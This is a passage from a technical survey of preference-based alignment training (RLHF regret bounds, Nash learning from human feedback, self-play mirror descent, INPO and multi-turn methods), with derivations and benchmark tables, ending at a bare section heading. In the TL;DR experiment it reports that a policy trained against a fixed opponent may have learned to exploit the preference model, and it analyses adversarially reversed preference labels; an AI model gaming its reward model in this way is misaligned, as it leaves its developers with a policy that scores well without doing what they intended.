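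The matrix H summarizes past duels. Near the best fit, the total loss on those duels is approximately quadratic, and H records its curvature in each direction. A surprising result moves the estimate a long way in an untested direction but barely moves it in one that thousands of duels have tested. An earlier method by Faury and others kept the same kind of matrix but used the exact loss for the newest duel, which has no closed-form minimum and takes time of order log t to minimize. Li and colleagues replace that loss with its second-order approximation, so the time per round no longer depends on t.

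The regret guarantee comes from the confidence set. Mirror descent keeps the estimate close to θ, and a separate rule picks the responses, so the guarantee requires a single fixed θ. Mirror descent over options can tolerate an adversary who changes the losses. Here, however, old duels keep their full weight in H, so an estimate based on many duels would adjust very slowly if the judges' preferences changed.

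What the learner can guarantee depends on who chooses the comparisons. If it chooses both prompts and responses, it asks about the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. After T comparisons its policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of d√(κ/T). In the case closest to a deployed chatbot, users supply the prompts and the learner chooses the two responses. The first response has the highest estimated reward. The second maximizes estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about how it compares with the first. Counting the average shortfall of both, the regret is of order

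d√(κT),

up to logarithmic factors, compared with dκ√T for Dueling RL. With ten features, rewards that differ by up to 10 and a million rounds, the new rate averages about 1.5 per round and the old one 220, when no learner can lose more than 10. The old rate would need 22 billion rounds to come down to 1.5.

With the constants from the proof, however, the algorithm would hardly learn anything from a dataset of realistic size. The fixed multiple of the identity matrix in H is 84√2 η(dL² + BL³), where L bounds the length of φ and B the length of θ. For 4,096 features and L = B = 1, this is about 1.1 million. Each step is then at most about four millionths long, so 30,000 comparisons could move the estimate no more than 0.12 from its starting point at zero.

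The version for language models departs from the theorem in other ways. It approximates the step using Hessian-vector products instead of forming H̃, and mimics the accumulated memory with a damping term that grows during the run. Instead of calculating the uncertainty of each pair, it samples several responses and ranks them with the reward model. It then compares the best response with the worst when collecting training data, and with another near the top in deployment.

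Li and colleagues tested this version with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one experiment each method could use only 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The accuracy is the percentage of held-out choices that the reward model predicted correctly:

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 4,876 s | 67.4 ± 0.5 | 4,653 s |
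| Maximum likelihood, chosen pairs | 69.8 ± 0.4 | 4,982 s | 67.3 ± 0.5 | 4,701 s |
| Mirror descent, random pairs | 69.0 ± 0.6 | 1,456 s | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 1,312 s |
| Mirror descent, chosen pairs | 70.4 ± 0.3 | 1,489 s | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 1,325 s |

Training took less than a third of the time. The differences in accuracy are small, and for Qwen they are within the error margins. In a longer run on 30,000 comparisons, mirror descent reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy than maximum likelihood trained by stochastic gradient descent. Li and colleagues also simulated deployment by feeding in UltraFeedback in 20 chunks. Their rule for choosing responses earned more reward than picking at random, picking the best two, or picking the best and the worst.

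### Recorded and fresh comparisons

A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect more comparisons where its estimates are uncertain. Suppose 10,000 recorded duels compare polite responses with rude ones, and only one compares a response that cites a source with one that doesn't. Uncertainty about a feature shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of duels that test it, so it is 100 times larger for citations than for politeness. If the best policy cites sources, the learner can't establish that from this dataset.

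The bound of Li and colleagues for a fixed dataset contains this quantity, the uncertainty about the average features of the best policy's responses. To achieve the bound, the learner has to be pessimistic, scoring each policy by its estimated reward minus the uncertainty in that estimate. This prevents it from choosing a policy merely because limited data made the estimate too high. A learner that can request new comparisons instead adds the uncertainty as a bonus, because trying uncertain responses reduces the uncertainty.

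Collecting fresh comparisons takes more resources. Bose and colleagues write that it requires frequent human feedback, repeated updates to a large model and continuous deployment to generate new responses. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of Claude and Llama 2 showed that rounds of fresh comparisons can improve a model significantly. Such rounds gather many comparisons between updates, whereas the regret theorems cover algorithms that update after every duel.

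Bose and colleagues propose a compromise, Hybrid Preference Optimization. In each round, the learner samples one response from its current policy and one from a second policy built from earlier policies, and a judge compares the two. The learner then fits its policy with the DPO loss on all the new comparisons and a sample of the recorded comparisons. An extra term lowers the probability of responses the second policy already produces, which pushes the learner towards new responses.

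Their theorem for linear rewards bounds the final shortfall by the order of

R_max e^(2R_max) √(d · d_hyb/T),

where d_hyb is the number of directions that the recorded data hardly cover. They conclude that the hybrid method beats the lower bounds for purely recorded and purely fresh data whenever d_hyb is well below d.

That conclusion is hard to accept. With 100 features, a million rounds and a recorded dataset of 100 duels that each test a different direction, every direction counts as covered, because its average coverage of 1/100 is far above the threshold, which is of order one in a million. So d_hyb is zero, and so is the bound. But an online learner could have run those 100 duels itself, and by the online lower bound its shortfall after 1,000,100 duels can still be of order 0.1. The error seems to be in the last step of the proof, which drops the covered directions from a sum. Each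 still contributes at least a constant, so the sum stays proportional to d, and recorded data can improve only the logarithmic factor. The exponential factor is also a problem, since it multiplies the bound by about 110,000 when R_max = 5.

The experiment supports the more modest idea that old comparisons can replace some new ones. It used a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses and a reward with 100 weights. Purely offline methods did badly on 500 recorded pairs. Starting from those same pairs, the hybrid method had a smaller shortfall than the online methods for the same total number of comparisons.

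### Logarithmic regret for the penalized objective

The KL penalty reduces the effect of small errors in the estimated rewards. Such errors make the learned policy π slightly different from π\*, and the shortfall β KL(π ‖ π\*) grows roughly with the square of that difference. Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and their true rewards differ by 1. Overestimating the difference by 0.2 produces a shortfall of 0.0037, and halving the error to 0.1 cuts the shortfall to 0.00095, about a quarter. Without the penalty, a learner that picks the response with the higher estimate can lose an amount proportional to the error.

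Over many rounds this changes the rate. Let D measure the complexity of the class of possible reward functions. If the error after t rounds is about √(D/t), the errors over T rounds sum to order √(DT), while their squares, divided by β, sum to order (D/β) log T. Zhao and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound of this kind. Their algorithm fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes as its next policy the one that maximizes the resulting penalized objective. With high probability, the bonus keeps the estimate from ever falling below the true reward. The proof can therefore bound the shortfall by the squared error on responses the current policy produces, which are the ones the learner gathers data about.

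Smaller values of β weaken the guarantee. With D = 100 and a million rounds, √(DT) is 10,000, while the logarithmic rate is about 1,400 if β is 1 and 14,000 if β is 0.1, ignoring constants. This dependence on β is also why logarithmic regret is consistent with the lower bound of Bose and colleagues, under which the average shortfall falls no faster than 1/√T. Their bound holds for some strength of the penalty, which may depend on T. If β shrinks like 1/√T, the logarithmic bound also gives an average regret of order 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor.

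Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each response, not the outcome of a duel. They remark that existing techniques would readily extend the result to preferences, but they don't carry out the extension. They also note that earlier work with preference feedback has an additional factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. They use numerical rewards because builders of reasoning models often have an absolute reward, such as whether an answer is correct, in which case they don't need comparisons.

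Low regret here also means something different from low regret in a duel. In the example with two responses, the penalized optimum picks the worse response 26.9 per cent of the time. A policy that matches this optimum has zero regret on the penalized objective, but over a million prompts its total reward is about 269,000 units lower than if it always chose the better response.

Deliberate exploration may not be necessary. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*, show that a learner can sample from the policy its current estimate recommends, without adding bonuses. The result covers both Bradley–Terry preferences and more general ones that no reward can represent, with recorded data and online. This helps in practice because bonuses are hard to compute for a language model.

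A short calculation suggests why it works. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z lies between 1 and e^(1/β), so a penalized optimum never changes any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β) from the reference policy. The learner therefore keeps sampling every response that the reference policy samples, however wrong the estimate is. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds contain factors exponential in 1/β, and e^(1/β) is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ for β = 0.01. Their analysis also treats a response as a single action, so it doesn't cover a conversation in which the user's replies depend on what the model wrote.

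### Wrong labels

Bradley–Terry allows for mistakes, but only of a particular kind, which become rare as the difference in reward grows. An annotator who clicks the wrong button errs just as often on easy pairs. If 10 per cent of labels are reversed at random, a response can't win more than 90 per cent of its duels, and the fitted difference in reward can't exceed ln 9, or 2.2:

| True difference | Win rate with 10% reversed | Fitted difference |
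|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 2.20 |

When 10% of the preference labels are reversed, the fitted reward model still ranks the responses correctly but underestimates the differences between their rewards. This changes the optimal policy under the KL penalty, which depends on the size of those differences. With β = 1, a true difference of 5 should multiply the odds in favour of the better response by 148, but the fitted difference multiplies them by only 8.5. If the developers know the reversal rate, they can correct for it by fitting a link function that ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

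Deliberate reversals are worse because an adversary can choose where to make them. Suppose A beats B with probability ½ + Δ. The adversary can make the two options look equal by reversing a share Δ of all the labels, always ones that A would have won. With C reversals, it can do this for about C/Δ rounds, during which the learner can't tell which option is better. In the worst case, the learner shows the wrong option at least half the time and loses Δ each time, so its regret is about C/2, whatever Δ is.

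So a regret term proportional to C is unavoidable. According to *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), Agarwal and others designed an algorithm for finite lists of options in 2021. Its regret has one term that is optimal without corruption and another that is linear in C. Saha and Gaillard later improved the second term. The 2024 paper studies the contextual version, which is closest to RLHF, when only a minority of the labels are adversarial.

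Bounds of this form are reassuring when the number of bad labels stays small, as when a few malicious users attack a large service. They are much less reassuring when a steady percentage of labels is bad. If an adversary controls 5 per cent of the labels, C is T/20, and the average regret may not fall to zero however long the learner runs.

### Do real judges fit the model?

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a noisy judge who fits the Bradley–Terry model from a consistent one who doesn't. Under Bradley–Terry, if every pair differed in reward by exactly 1, even the true reward function would predict only 73.1 per cent of choices. The reward models of Li and colleagues predict about 70 per cent of held-out choices, and that figure isn't by itself evidence against Bradley–Terry. UltraFeedback is also a doubtful guide to human judges, because its labels come from ratings by GPT-4.

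A sharper test uses three responses, since under Bradley–Terry the win rates of A over B and of B over C determine the win rate of A over C. Pooled comparisons can fail this test even when each annotator fits the model perfectly. Suppose half of the annotators value A above B by 2 and B above C by 2, while the other half are indifferent among all three. A then beats B 69 per cent of the time, as B does C. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to those two results predicts that A beats C 83 per cent of the time, but the pooled annotators choose A only 74 per cent of the time.

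Here the fitted reward at least puts the responses in the right order. When groups of annotators rank the responses differently, as the users did in the table without a Condorcet winner, their pooled choices can form a cycle. More data will make the reward estimates more precise, but no reward function can reproduce such a cycle.

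## Alignment as a game between policies: self-play with mirror descent, 2023 to 2024

A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to cyclic preferences still ranks the responses, but the ranking depends on which responses the judges happened to compare. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 do without a reward and treat training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response the judge prefers. Without a KL penalty, the best strategy in this game is a von Neumann winner, which mirror descent can find by training a single policy against itself.

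### What a reward fitted to a cycle measures

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when both responses in every comparison come from the same policy π, such a fit with unlimited data predicts the correct average win rate of each response against π, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reward ranks responses by how often they beat responses sampled from π. It is a kind of Borda score that weights each opposing response by its probability under π.

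In the earlier table without a Condorcet winner, A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent. If π produces A, B and C equally often, their average win rates are 0.57, 0.43 and 0.50, and the fitted reward ranks A first. If π produces C 80 per cent of the time and A and B 10 per cent each, the averages are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50, and B ranks first. RLHF changes the policy, so when developers collect new comparisons after a round of training, the top-ranked response can change even if the judges' preferences have not.

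Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that the first is preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimates are correct whichever policy produced the responses, but with limited data it will be less accurate on unusual responses. On a set of human comparisons of text summaries, their preference model matched about 78 per cent of the choices at its peak, compared with about 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size.

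They also argue that a game represents a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three groups of people compare three responses. Each group has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, response 1 gets the highest fitted reward, and a policy that maximizes reward always chooses it. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy always chooses response 2. The von Neumann winner chooses each response with probability close to one third in both cases.

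In practice, the KL penalty weakens the contrast. With group shares of 32.3, 33.8 and 33.8 per cent, the fitted rewards are only about 0.01, −0.01 and 0. If the reference policy gives each response equal probability and β is 0.1, the usual RLHF optimum assigns them probabilities of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, which is also nearly even. The abrupt switch appears only when the penalty is tiny.

Rewards and win rates can rank policies differently even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, as they did for the two policies with random returns. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. Suppose a strong penalty forces the policy to produce the first response twice as often as the second. A mixture of the first two in that ratio has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third, but it loses to the third in 50.5 per cent of comparisons.

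### The penalized game

Write q(π, π′) for the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts, and ρ for the reference policy. The game's payoff is

G(π, π′) = q(π, π′) − β KL(π ‖ ρ) + β KL(π′ ‖ ρ).

The first player chooses π to maximize G, and the second chooses π′ to minimize it. Each player therefore wants to win duels without moving far from the reference policy. Swapping the two policies turns G into 1 − G, so neither player has an advantage.

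G is concave in π and convex in π′, so by the minimax theorem there is a policy π\* with G(π\*, π′) ≥ ½ for every π′. In terms of duels, this means

q(π\*, π′) ≥ ½ + β [KL(π\* ‖ ρ) − KL(π′ ‖ ρ)].

So π\* wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from the reference policy than π\* is. A policy further away may beat it, but β limits the margin.

Against an opponent who plays π\*, the first player faces the usual RLHF objective, with the win rate against π\* as the reward. The closed form for that objective gives

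π\*(a) = ρ(a) e^(q(a, π\*)/β)/Z.

Nobody can compute π\* directly from this equation, because π\* appears on both sides. But the equation shows that there is only one solution. If π and π′ both satisfy it, take the logarithm of each version, subtract, multiply by π(a) − π′(a) and sum over all responses. One side is then KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π), and the other is

[q(π, π) + q(π′, π′) − q(π, π′) − q(π′, π)]/β = (½ + ½ − 1)/β = 0.

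Both divergences must be zero, so the two policies are the same. Without the penalty there can be several von Neumann winners.

For the cyclic table and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, the solutions are:

| β | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.596 | 49.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.386 | 0.174 | 0.440 | 47.9% |

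A penalty of 0.1 moves the policy far from the von Neumann winner but lowers its win rate against its strongest opponent by only about two percentage points.

### One learner is enough

Sparring approaches a von Neumann winner with two no-regret learners. In a symmetric game the second learner is redundant. If both start from the same policy and use the same deterministic update, they face the same loss in every round and their policies never differ. One learner can therefore play against its own current policy πₜ, with the loss

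ℓₜ(π) = −q(π, πₜ) + β KL(π ‖ ρ).

If its regret against any fixed policy π is at most R after T rounds, then

Σ [G(π, πₜ) − ½] ≤ R,

because every policy wins exactly half its duels against itself. Let π̄ be the average of the policies π₁, …, π_T. Since G is convex in its second argument, G(π, π̄) is at most the average of the values G(π, πₜ), and so

G(π, π̄) ≤ ½ + R/T for every π.

By symmetry, G(π̄, π) ≥ ½ − R/T as well. The duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from π̄, is therefore at most 2R/T. A regret of order √T gives a duality gap of order T^(−1/2).

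For the mirror-descent step, the gradient of ℓₜ at πₜ has the entry −q(a, πₜ) + β ln(πₜ(a)/ρ(a)) for response a, plus a constant that has no effect. Putting this into the exponential-weights update gives

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ πₜ(a)^(1−ηβ) ρ(a)^(ηβ) e^(η q(a, πₜ)),

where ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side to sum to 1. In each round, the learner moves some of the way back towards the reference policy and then favours responses that beat its current ones.

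With three responses, no penalty and 10,000 rounds, the full-information bound on regret is 148, so the average policy wins at least 48.5 per cent of its duels against any policy. Both results require the learner to know q(a, πₜ) exactly for every response.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, state the corresponding bound for a learner that starts from the reference policy. The duality gap is of order

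max(Bβ, 1) √(D/T),

where D is the largest KL divergence between a permitted policy and ρ, and B limits how far the logarithm of any response's probability can move from its value under ρ. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the bound. But if D is 100, the bound still needs about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, to bring the gap down to 0.1.

The guarantee applies to the average policy π̄. To use that policy, a developer would have to store every past version of the language model and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the models' parameters takes far less storage, but it generally produces a different policy.

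### Win rates as rewards

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) turns self-play into a practical training method called Self-Play Preference Optimization. The learner draws several samples from its current policy and scores each one by how often it beats the others. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can then use this score as its reward.

For example, if the learner draws four trajectories and they win three, two, one and none of their three duels, their rewards are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The opponents are independent draws from πₜ, so the reward of trajectory a is an unbiased estimate of q(a, πₜ), the quantity in the mirror-descent step. This reward works for cyclic preferences because it can change as the policy changes. In the cyclic table, B's reward is high while the policy mostly produces C and low once the policy mostly produces A.

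The reward also works when the judge's verdict can't be split into a score for each action. A robot's whole run, for example, gets one number at the end, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm handles the credit assignment. Wang and colleagues had used two learners for a similar reduction, each in its own copy of the environment, whereas self-play needs only one learner.

As with Wang and colleagues' two learners, the guarantee requires an algorithm that can handle changing rewards, and there is generally no proof that an algorithm can do so with deep neural networks. The method also compares every pair of samples, which takes six judgements for four samples and 28 for eight. Swamy and others tested it on control tasks, where a program can usually act as the judge. The number of comparisons would matter much more with human judges.

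### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the final policy, and not just the average, approaches π\*. In each round the learner first mixes its current policy with the reference policy:

mₜ(a) ∝ πₜ(a)^(1−ηβ) ρ(a)^(ηβ).

It then takes a mirror step from mₜ, using win rates against mₜ:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ mₜ(a) e^(η q(a, mₜ)).

This update differs from the self-play update only in the opponent, which is mₜ instead of πₜ. The mixture is geometric, so it averages log probabilities. If the current policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference policy gives each 0.5, and ηβ is 0.5, the mixture gives them 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary average would give 0.7 and 0.3.

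This small change makes the proof work out neatly. By the usual mirror-descent argument, the step from mₜ satisfies

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π\* ‖ mₜ) + η[½ − q(π\*, mₜ)] + 2η².

The definition of the mixture also gives

KL(π\* ‖ mₜ) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + ηβ[KL(π\* ‖ ρ) − KL(mₜ ‖ ρ)].

When one substitutes the second inequality into the first, the terms multiplied by η, apart from the shrinking divergence, add up to η[½ − G(π\*, mₜ)]. This is never positive, because π\* solves the game. In ordinary self-play, the win rate would refer to πₜ and the penalty to mₜ, so the two would not combine into a value of G. What remains is

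KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + 2η².

Each round therefore removes a fraction ηβ of the distance to π\* and adds a small error. With steps of η = 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most

8/(β²(T + 1)).

The rate doesn't depend on how many responses there are or how unlikely the rarest one is, but it depends heavily on β. The paper's experiment uses β = 0.008, which gives a bound of 12.5 after 10,000 rounds. A policy at that distance could give a typical response from π\* about four millionths of the probability it should have. The general mirror-descent proof has η²/2 where the paper's proof has 2η². Using η²/2 would reduce the bound to about 3.1, which is still too large to be of much use. Even this sharper bound would take more than 300,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

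#### Training a summarizer

To apply this to a language model, Munos and colleagues train the network by policy gradient. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response y and the mixture writes a response y′. The update then moves the network's parameters in the direction

∇ ln π(y) · [q(y, y′) − ½ − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))].

If y is likely to beat y′, the update makes y more probable, unless the current policy already gives y a much higher probability than the reference policy does. Subtracting ½ makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

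This version departs from the theorem in four ways. It takes one gradient step where the theorem requires the exact mirror step, and it gets its win rates from a learned preference model. It mixes the two policies one token at a time because the normalizing constant for whole responses is infeasible to compute, and this doesn't give quite the same mixture. Finally, it keeps the reference policy's weight in the mixture fixed during training, whereas in the theorem that weight is 2/(t + 2), which falls to 0.0002 after 10,000 rounds.

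The test task was to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, which comes from Reddit. Munos and colleagues trained the preference model on 92,820 human comparisons and started every policy from the same supervised model, which also served as the reference policy. After 10,000 training steps, a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the summaries. Each win rate below comes from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points:

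| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94.3 per cent of the time but lost to nearly everything else. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to exploit the preference model. The best policy was trained against an opponent that included a small share of the reference policy. As that share increased, the win rate against RLHF fell from 59.8 to 51.9 per cent, then rose to 56.1 per cent. These changes exceed the margin of error, but chance differences between training runs probably contributed to them, so the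 exact best share is uncertain.

They also approximated the average policy with an exponential moving average of the network's parameters, which is easier to compute. Four versions of this won between 32 and 51 per cent of their pairwise comparisons against RLHF.

These results don't establish that solving the game works better than maximizing a reward. The RLHF baseline used a different learned model and a different penalty strength, and Munos and colleagues write that they were not trying to show that one method is superior. The policy with a weight of 0.125 also beat each of the 13 other models in the comparison, making it the Condorcet winner. Identifying the best model in this test therefore didn't require a method that can handle cyclic preferences.

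### INPO

The self-play update requires q(a, πₜ), the chance that response a beats a random response from the current policy. Estimating this separately for each response takes many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) avoids the estimate by fitting the next policy directly to wins and losses, much as DPO does for a fixed reward.

The derivation begins by taking logarithms in the update for πₜ₊₁. Define a score for each response under a candidate policy π:

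s(a) = ln π(a) − ηβ ln ρ(a) − (1 − ηβ) ln πₜ(a).

If π is the exact mirror step, then s(a) equals η q(a, πₜ) plus a constant. As in DPO, the constant cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

s(a) − s(a′) = η[q(a, πₜ) − q(a′, πₜ)].

One could therefore find πₜ₊₁ by minimizing the average squared difference between the two sides, over pairs that πₜ produces. The unknown win rates are still on the right. Zhang and colleagues show that the following loss has the same minimizer:

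average of [s(winner) − s(loser) − η/2]².

To see why, expand the square. The squared term is the same in both losses, so only the term that multiplies the difference in scores can matter. For a given pair, the average of s(winner) − s(loser) is

[2q(a, a′) − 1] · [s(a) − s(a′)].

Averaging over the opponent a′, an independent draw from πₜ, turns the win probability q(a, a′) into q(a, πₜ), and averaging over a does the same for a′. The result is twice the average of [2q(a, πₜ) − 1] s(a). Expanding the original loss gives the same expression, because the average win rate of πₜ against itself is one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

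A single bit is enough because its average over opponents is the win rate, just as a single outcome could replace a gradient in the duelling algorithms. In the experiments β is 0.0025 and η is about 133. If one response wins 60 per cent of its duels against the current policy and another wins 40 per cent, their scores should differ by 0.2 × 133, or about 27. Spread evenly over a response of 100 tokens, this difference makes each token about 31 per cent more likely. The target for each recorded duel is larger, at 67, but wins and losses partly cancel in the average.

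Zhang and colleagues also prove convergence for the final policy. Its distance from π\* is at most

32C²/(β²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bβ, 1).

This bound has the same dependence on T and β as the bound for Nash-MD, but it has a larger constant and requires the extra assumption that B is finite. The theorem covers exact mirror steps, and the paper leaves the effect of learning from a finite number of comparisons to future work. The experiments ran INPO for only three rounds, for which the bound is above one million, so the theorem doesn't explain INPO's performance in them.

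#### The benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised model based on LLaMA-3-8B and used a new set of prompts in each round. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt. A tournament scored by a judge model picked the best and worst responses in 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on these two responses only if the supposed best one also won a final direct comparison.

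This selection breaks the equivalence between the two losses, which requires both responses to be independent draws from πₜ. If the judge ranked all responses consistently and never erred, the best of eight would on average beat 89 per cent of the policy's responses and the worst would beat 11 per cent. The exact mirror step would then separate their scores by about 0.78η, while the training loss has a target of 0.5η. In this simple case, the selection acts roughly like a smaller step. Its effect is harder to predict when the judge is noisy or the preferences are cyclic.

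One set of runs used a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge during training, and another used a preference model that compares two responses directly. No humans took part in either. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and corrects for length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4.

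| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Repeated DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

SPPO, by Wu and others, also uses no-regret learning but estimates each response's win rate. Despite the similar name, it is not Swamy and others' algorithm. By the standards of 2024, the eight-billion-parameter model trained with INPO did very well for its size. It scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, where Opus scored 40.5 per cent, but far lower on Arena-Hard, with 37.8 per cent against 60.4.

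On AlpacaEval, INPO trained with a reward model, which can't represent cyclic preferences, beats repeated DPO by 9.3 percentage points. Switching to the preference model adds another 5.0, so most of the improvement doesn't come from allowing cycles. Some of that 5.0-point gain may come from the preference model's greater accuracy, since it also outperforms the reward model on a separate benchmark for such models.

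Removing the penalty for diverging from the reference policy made less difference, lowering the AlpacaEval score from 42.6 to 41.6 per cent with the preference model and from 37.6 to 35.4 with the reward model. Training didn't seem to damage other abilities much. The average score on six academic benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.0, mainly because of better results on school mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions. The score on graduate-level science questions fell from 30.2 to 28.9.

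### Whole conversations

A policy that gives the preferred reply at each turn may not produce the preferred conversation. If a user asks a vague question, a judge who sees only the next reply may prefer a direct answer over a request for more details. But the judge may prefer the request after seeing the user's reply and the quality of the final answer. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore ask the judge to compare two complete conversations that began from the same prompt.

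They model a conversation as an episode of H turns. The state is the dialogue so far, the action is the model's next reply, and the user's response determines the next state. As in Wang and colleagues' reduction, the judge compares only the final states of the two episodes, but a final state can contain the whole conversation, so the judge can still take all of it into account.

The players are again two policies, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the distributions of conversations that a policy and the reference policy produce. Given the dialogue so far, the user's replies have the same probabilities under both policies, so these unknown probabilities cancel from the ratio inside the logarithm. The penalty is therefore the sum of the divergences between the two policies at each turn, averaged over conversations that the first policy produces. Shani and colleagues prove that this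 game also has exactly one solution.

Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses a preference-based version of the Q-function. Leaving the penalty aside, Qₜ(x, y) is the probability that the model wins if it gives reply y in state x and then follows its current policy, when the opponent is a complete conversation by the same current policy. The learner updates each state separately:

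πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x)^(1−ηβ) ρ(y|x)^(ηβ) e^(η Qₜ(x, y)).

This is the self-play update with Qₜ in place of the win rate. By the performance-difference lemma, low regret in each state is enough for low regret over whole episodes.

As an example, say that answering a vague question directly satisfies the user 40 per cent of the time, while asking for details first satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time. The judge always prefers a conversation with a satisfied user and otherwise chooses at random. If the current policy answers directly 80 per cent of the time, it satisfies half its users. A satisfying conversation then wins 75 per cent of its duels and an unsatisfying one 25 per cent, so the values are

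Q(answer) = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45,

Q(ask) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

With η = 1 and no penalty, one update multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.25, or 1.28, which raises the probability of asking from 20 to about 24 per cent without requiring a judge to assess whether asking was a good move.

Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the solution of the game in the tabular case, where the policy has a separate entry for each reply in each state. They prove similar results for a variant that, like Nash-MD, plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies. According to Munos and colleagues, the final policy of MTPO converges, but at a speed that depends on the smallest nonzero probability the reference policy gives to any response. That probability is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ if all of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses have nonzero probability.

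The same theory covers a single response, with each token as an action. The learner then only has to normalize over the vocabulary at each step instead of over every possible response. This makes the update much easier to compute, although the number of states is still enormous.

#### Teaching and selling

For the main experiment, Shani and colleagues created Education Dialogue, a task in which a teacher guides a student through a randomly chosen topic. They built the environment by prompting Google's Gemini model. The task has no numerical reward, and the preference between two conversations comes from written principles that define effective learning. They trained T5-large, a small language model by 2024 standards.

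Shani and colleagues found that multi-turn methods, which learn from whole conversations, did significantly better than single-turn methods, which treat each turn as a separate problem. Among the multi-turn methods, learning directly from preferences also beat an RLHF version that first fits a reward to whole conversations. They had proved that this RLHF version converges to the best policy for its learned reward, so both methods had a theoretical guarantee in the tabular case.

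Neither guarantee covers the experiment, which trains a neural network with policy gradients. Each update changes the network's behaviour in many states at once, whereas the theorem treats every state separately. Training can also cover only a tiny fraction of possible dialogues, so the network has to estimate most values of Q from similar conversations. The simulated student may also respond to teaching differently from a real one, so a policy that does well here could have adapted to Gemini's habits.

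A second experiment tested how much worse the learner does when it sees only preferences. In the Car Dealer task, from the LMRL-Gym collection of language tasks, the model plays a dealer who tries to sell a car for as much as possible. One learner used the sale price as an exact reward, while another saw only which conversation was better. The preference-based learner did about as well as the reward-based one. Asking for a high price can be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale, even if a judge scoring that turn alone might consider it a mistake.

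## Average policy or final policy: convergence results from 2024 to 2026

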